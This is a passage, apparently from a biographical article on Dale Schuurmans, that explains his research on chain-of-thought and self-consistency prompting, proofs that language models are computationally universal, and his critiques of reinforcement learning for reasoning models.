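In 2022 Schuurmans co-authored three papers, none as lead author, on getting language models to solve problems in steps. The methods left the model itself unchanged and relied on autoregressive decoding, in which a model generates one token at a time and feeds each token back as input for the next. This lets the model use intermediate results it has already generated.

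In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its working written out. The model imitated the format and wrote a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the answer right.

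On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, eight worked examples more than doubled the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the improved score as 56.5 per cent. The previous best was 55 per cent, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on thousands of such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

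Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, it did no better than with ordinary prompting, so the extra tokens alone weren't enough. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. This suggests the model was using what it had written. They left open whether this counted as reasoning.

The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and most models below 10 billion did worse with it. The wording of the worked examples could also matter. On a task about tracking coin flips, accuracy was 99.6 per cent with one person's examples and 71.4 per cent with another's.

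A single chain can also go wrong at any step. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model produce 40 chains for each question, choosing tokens partly at random, and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. If each chain has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the right answer and at most a 20 per cent chance of reaching any particular wrong one, the right answer gets about 16 of the 40 votes and the most common wrong answer at most about 8. The vote is then usually right even though most chains are wrong. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting lowers the chance of getting the question right.

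On GSM8K, self-consistency raised PaLM's score from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent but required generating 40 times as much text. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the chain did not improve the score (74.1 per cent at best), because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

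Chain-of-thought prompting worked less well on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. Asked to join the last letters of the words in a name, PaLM was almost perfect on two-word names, the length used in the examples, but got 65.8 per cent right on four-word names. To address this, Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a problem into easier ones and then solves them in order, with each earlier question and answer added to the prompt. For a four-word name, it can join the letters of the first two words, then add the third and the fourth. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SCAN, a benchmark in which a program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On commands that required longer sequences than the examples, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model got at least 99 per cent right with least-to-most prompting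 and 16 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting.

Users now rarely need such prompts, because developers train models to reason step by step during post-training, after the models have learned to predict text. The model writes many chains of thought for problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the approach widely known. The training usually uses a form of policy gradient, which Schuurmans later criticized as a way to train language models.

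## Google DeepMind: what language models can compute and be trained to do, 2023–2026

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London AI company it had owned since 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Schuurmans moved to the merged organization. Google and CIFAR list him as a research director, while his own web page lists him as a research scientist. His post was separate from DeepMind's Edmonton office, which opened in 2017 under Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. DeepMind announced the closure of that office in January 2023, when Schuurmans was still at Google Brain.

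"Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators", which Schuurmans wrote with Sherry Yang and others, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper introduced a model that generates video of what would happen after a given action.

His own papers from this period ask a more basic question, which is whether a language model can carry out any algorithm at all.

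### A language model with an external memory

The standard tool for such questions is the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. One entry might be "in state A, on reading 0, write 0, move right and switch to state B". According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, there is a Turing machine for every algorithm.

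A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Showing that a system can imitate one universal machine therefore proves that the system is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm given the right program and unlimited time and memory. Schuurmans used U₁₅,₂, a very small universal machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has 30 entries.

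A language model that reads only a limited stretch of text has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot simulate a universal Turing machine alone. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, which held the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each state. At every step, a short program put the symbol under the head into the current state's prompt. In effect, the prompt for state A gave the result as "write 0, move right, go to B" unless the symbol was 1, in which case the result was "write 1, move right, stay in A". The model had to write out the correct result, which the program then used to update the memory.

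In one state, the machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so 29 prompts cover all 30 entries. The model answered all 29 correctly, with randomness switched off so its answers would not vary. These 29 checks complete the proof because the computation uses no other prompts, however long it runs.

Schuurmans called the model's behaviour "brittle". Some other models failed, and he could get this one to follow "if–then" instructions reliably, but not "if–then–else". The outside program also did some of the computation, though he limited it to matching patterns and adding or subtracting 1 so that it could not be the source of the universality. The result still left open what a model could do without such help.

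### Lag systems

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed the external memory. They used Lag systems, a model of computation Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system applies a list of rules to a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, adds the matching rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. This is close to autoregressive decoding, which adds tokens to the end of a text.

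A Turing machine's head can move both ways along the tape, whereas a Lag system always reads from the front of its string. Schuurmans and colleagues handled this difference by marking the head's position and letting the string rotate. In the example below, parentheses show where the head is in a four-letter string. The system reads two letters and copies the first to the end. The copy gets parentheses only if the second letter has them.

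| Step | Letters read | Added to the end | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A B (C) D |
| 1 | A B | A | B (C) D A |
| 2 | B (C) | (B) | (C) D A (B) |
| 3 | (C) D | C | D A (B) C |
| 4 | D A | D | A (B) C D |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order and the head has moved one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder, because the mark has to go almost all the way round and the system needs several other marks to keep track of where it started. In the full construction, with a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the right takes 980,400.

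Translating U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system in this way gave 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow. Without them, the system could never use more memory than its input took up, so it would not be universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues put all 2,027 rules into a system prompt, the instructions that come before every input, and gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 two symbols at a time. The model produced the right output for every rule.

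They described the model as "unaided", which is true only if the decoding procedure counts as part of the model. That procedure selects the next two symbols and adds the model's output to the end of a string that may be far longer than the model can read at once. Ordinary chatbots don't work this way, although the procedure is the same as normal decoding when the whole input fits. The paper also proves that, with this kind of decoding, a plain lookup table from two symbols to the next one or two can be universal, so universality alone is easy to achieve. It is more surprising that a model trained on human text could follow 2,027 arbitrary rules from a prompt without a mistake.

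### Untrained models

At the end of the 2024 paper, Schuurmans and his co-authors conjectured that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training on text only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They acknowledged that this conjecture was extreme.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, first repeated the result for a trained model, using a translation of U₁₅,₂ with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. A version of Gemini had passed this test, but Google had since retired that version, so nobody else could check the result. They switched to Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, and found a system prompt with which it got all 1,857 rules right.

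An untrained network can't follow written instructions. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore kept the network's random weights fixed and trained two smaller networks around it, an encoder that turns each symbol into an input and a decoder that turns the output back into a symbol. They tried three types of network, including the attention networks used in language models, with 30 random starts for each. Once the networks were 64 units wide, training in every run produced an encoder and decoder that let the network carry out all 1,857 rules correctly.

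There was no system prompt, so the information about the rules had to come from the trained code. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, so the untrained, random network had to combine the two symbols. The network acted as a processor and the code as its program. These networks were small and were not untrained copies of Llama, so the experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it for every large model.

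Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that training improves "programmability", or how easily a user can get a model to do a particular computation. They argued that models fail at planning or mathematics because the user has not found the right prompt, rather than because of an inherent computational limit. They acknowledged that finding this prompt can be difficult. Their argument is correct in principle, but the prompt may be as long and as hard to find as a computer program.

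Universality also doesn't make a model reliable. The proofs assume unlimited generation without errors. They can rule errors out only because the model receives a small set of inputs, each of which the researchers have checked. In ordinary reasoning the text keeps growing, and nobody can check every case in advance. A model that gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake.

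### Explaining an algorithm and executing it

In August 2025 Schuurmans gave a keynote, *Language Models and Computation*, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. He used the same abstract that November for a lecture at the University of Toronto, *Large Language Models and Computation*. In the abstract, he describes "severe computational limits" on what post-training can achieve and says that taking them into account can improve the results.

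He set out the argument at a spring 2026 workshop at the Institute for Mathematical and Statistical Innovation (IMSI) in Chicago. The institute's summary, *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), begins with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited point and updating the distances to its neighbours. A language model can explain the algorithm fluently, but it must make mistakes when it carries out the algorithm itself on a large enough network.

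He attributed this to the fixed amount of computation a model does for each token. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes every token through the same number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of successive steps before producing the next one. Choosing the best first move can require many more. Suppose one road out of town is 1 kilometre long and leaves 10 kilometres to go, while another is 5 kilometres long and leaves 2. The second is better, because the whole route is 7 kilometres rather than 11. In a large road network, the link that determines the best first move can be arbitrarily far away. According to IMSI, a model trained to name the best first move straight away learns to give plausible moves instead.

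Writing out a chain of thought gives the model more steps, but each one must be small enough to do in a single pass. Schuurmans illustrated this with logic problems. If A is true, and A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, a model can establish B, then C, then D, using one rule each time. If it has to write C before B, C is still true, but the model must work out B without writing it down. In his experiments, models trained on demonstrations in the right order reached about 90 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when the same kind of steps were in scrambled order. This fits the finding from 2022 that a chain of thought doesn't help if it comes after the answer. IMSI's summary doesn't give the size of the models or the problems, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies.

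The argument about Dijkstra's algorithm concerns networks of every size. It does not establish the size at which a particular model will fail, or rule out success on a particular hard problem. Finding a proof of one theorem, however difficult, is a different task from executing an algorithm correctly on every possible input. A model can also avoid the problem by writing Dijkstra's algorithm as a program and running it on an ordinary computer.

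### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the model learns from its own attempts. It had to produce every step itself, so these attempts can't contain the hidden gaps between steps that spoil some human demonstrations. According to IMSI's summary, this has led to real gains.

Schuurmans had also helped to measure such gains in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north"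 and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rules.

| Task | Before this training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

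Supervised training made the model worse under the new rules every time, while reinforcement learning made it better, though only by about 3 points in the card game. The "before" model had already had some supervised training. Without it, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the text version of the card game failed because the model's answers were too long and rambling to earn useful rewards. Reinforcement learning also could not undo the damage from too much supervised training.

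The gap in generalization between reinforcement learning and supervised training may also depend on the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing it by filtering the supervised training examples. It also cites evidence that fairly small models can reason better after supervised training on another model's outputs than after reinforcement learning.

At IMSI, Schuurmans mainly criticized policy gradient, a training method with which accuracy often rises, levels off and then collapses. He argued that the usual explanation, that the model has stopped exploring, misses the cause. The usual remedy is to make the model's choices more varied, but if most of the probability has drifted away from the correct solutions, adding randomness spreads the attempts out without bringing them back. The failures that Chu and colleagues found from bad starting points are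 consistent with his explanation, although they didn't test it directly.

He also said that the average time policy gradient takes to find an optimal solution has no limit. This seems to conflict with a 2025 paper he co-wrote with Robertson, Chu and colleagues, *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*. The paper proves that REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, reaches an optimal policy with any constant step size in decision problems of limited length. It also proves that, when there is only one decision to make, REINFORCE never completely stops trying any action.

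The two claims are compatible, because a process can be certain to finish and still have an infinite average time. Suppose training takes 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. It always finishes, but each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore little use in practice without some limit on the time.

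Value-based training, which estimates how good each partial solution is, has a different problem. Estimating the value of a partial chain of thought requires predicting how the rest will go, and the computation this takes grows faster than the length of what remains. One pass through the network does a fixed amount of computation, so the estimates can match no policy that the model could follow. This closely resembles the delusional bias that Schuurmans and his colleagues found in Q-learning in 2018.

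According to IMSI's summary, Schuurmans concluded that developers mostly apply reinforcement learning to language models "in ways that cannot work". The same summary describes gains, so this makes sense only as a claim about learning algorithms that work at every size. It doesn't mean that the training fails to produce more useful models.

### Two tentative remedies

"The problems are clear," Schuurmans said at the workshop. "The solutions are not." One of the two ideas he offered was to let models reuse memory. An ordinary program can overwrite a value it no longer needs, but a chain of thought only gets longer, so the model has to find what it needs in a growing amount of old text. Learning to store and look up a few values might help a model learn procedures that still work on larger problems.

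The other idea was to change the reward. He argued that redundancy is the real problem with long chains of thought, which developers often penalize for their length. He suggested penalizing the difference between a chain and its shortest compressed version, so that a long chain would not be penalized for its length if it needed every step.

A few months earlier, he had taken a different approach with Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a number γ, slightly below 1, once for every reasoning token. The table gives the average reward for three imaginary policies to illustrate why the choice of γ matters.

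| Policy | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.724 | 0.294 |
| 80% correct, 500 tokens | 0.761 | 0.485 |
| 70% correct, 100 tokens | 0.693 | 0.633 |

With γ at 0.9999, the best policy is the shorter of the two most accurate ones. At 0.999, the penalty is too strong, and the least accurate policy ranks first. Ayoub and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is always the one with the shortest reasoning among the most accurate. In their experiments on GSM8K and other sets of math problems, answers became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. The training method was a form of policy gradient.

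If a model can be just as accurate with half the tokens, the rest were presumably redundant, so discounting and a penalty on redundancy would both reward the shorter chain. On a hard problem that needs a long chain, discounting reduces the reward for solving it, which a penalty on redundancy would avoid. But that penalty is much harder to calculate. If the compressed version means the shortest program that would generate the chain, no algorithm can find it in every case, so training would have to rely on an approximation.
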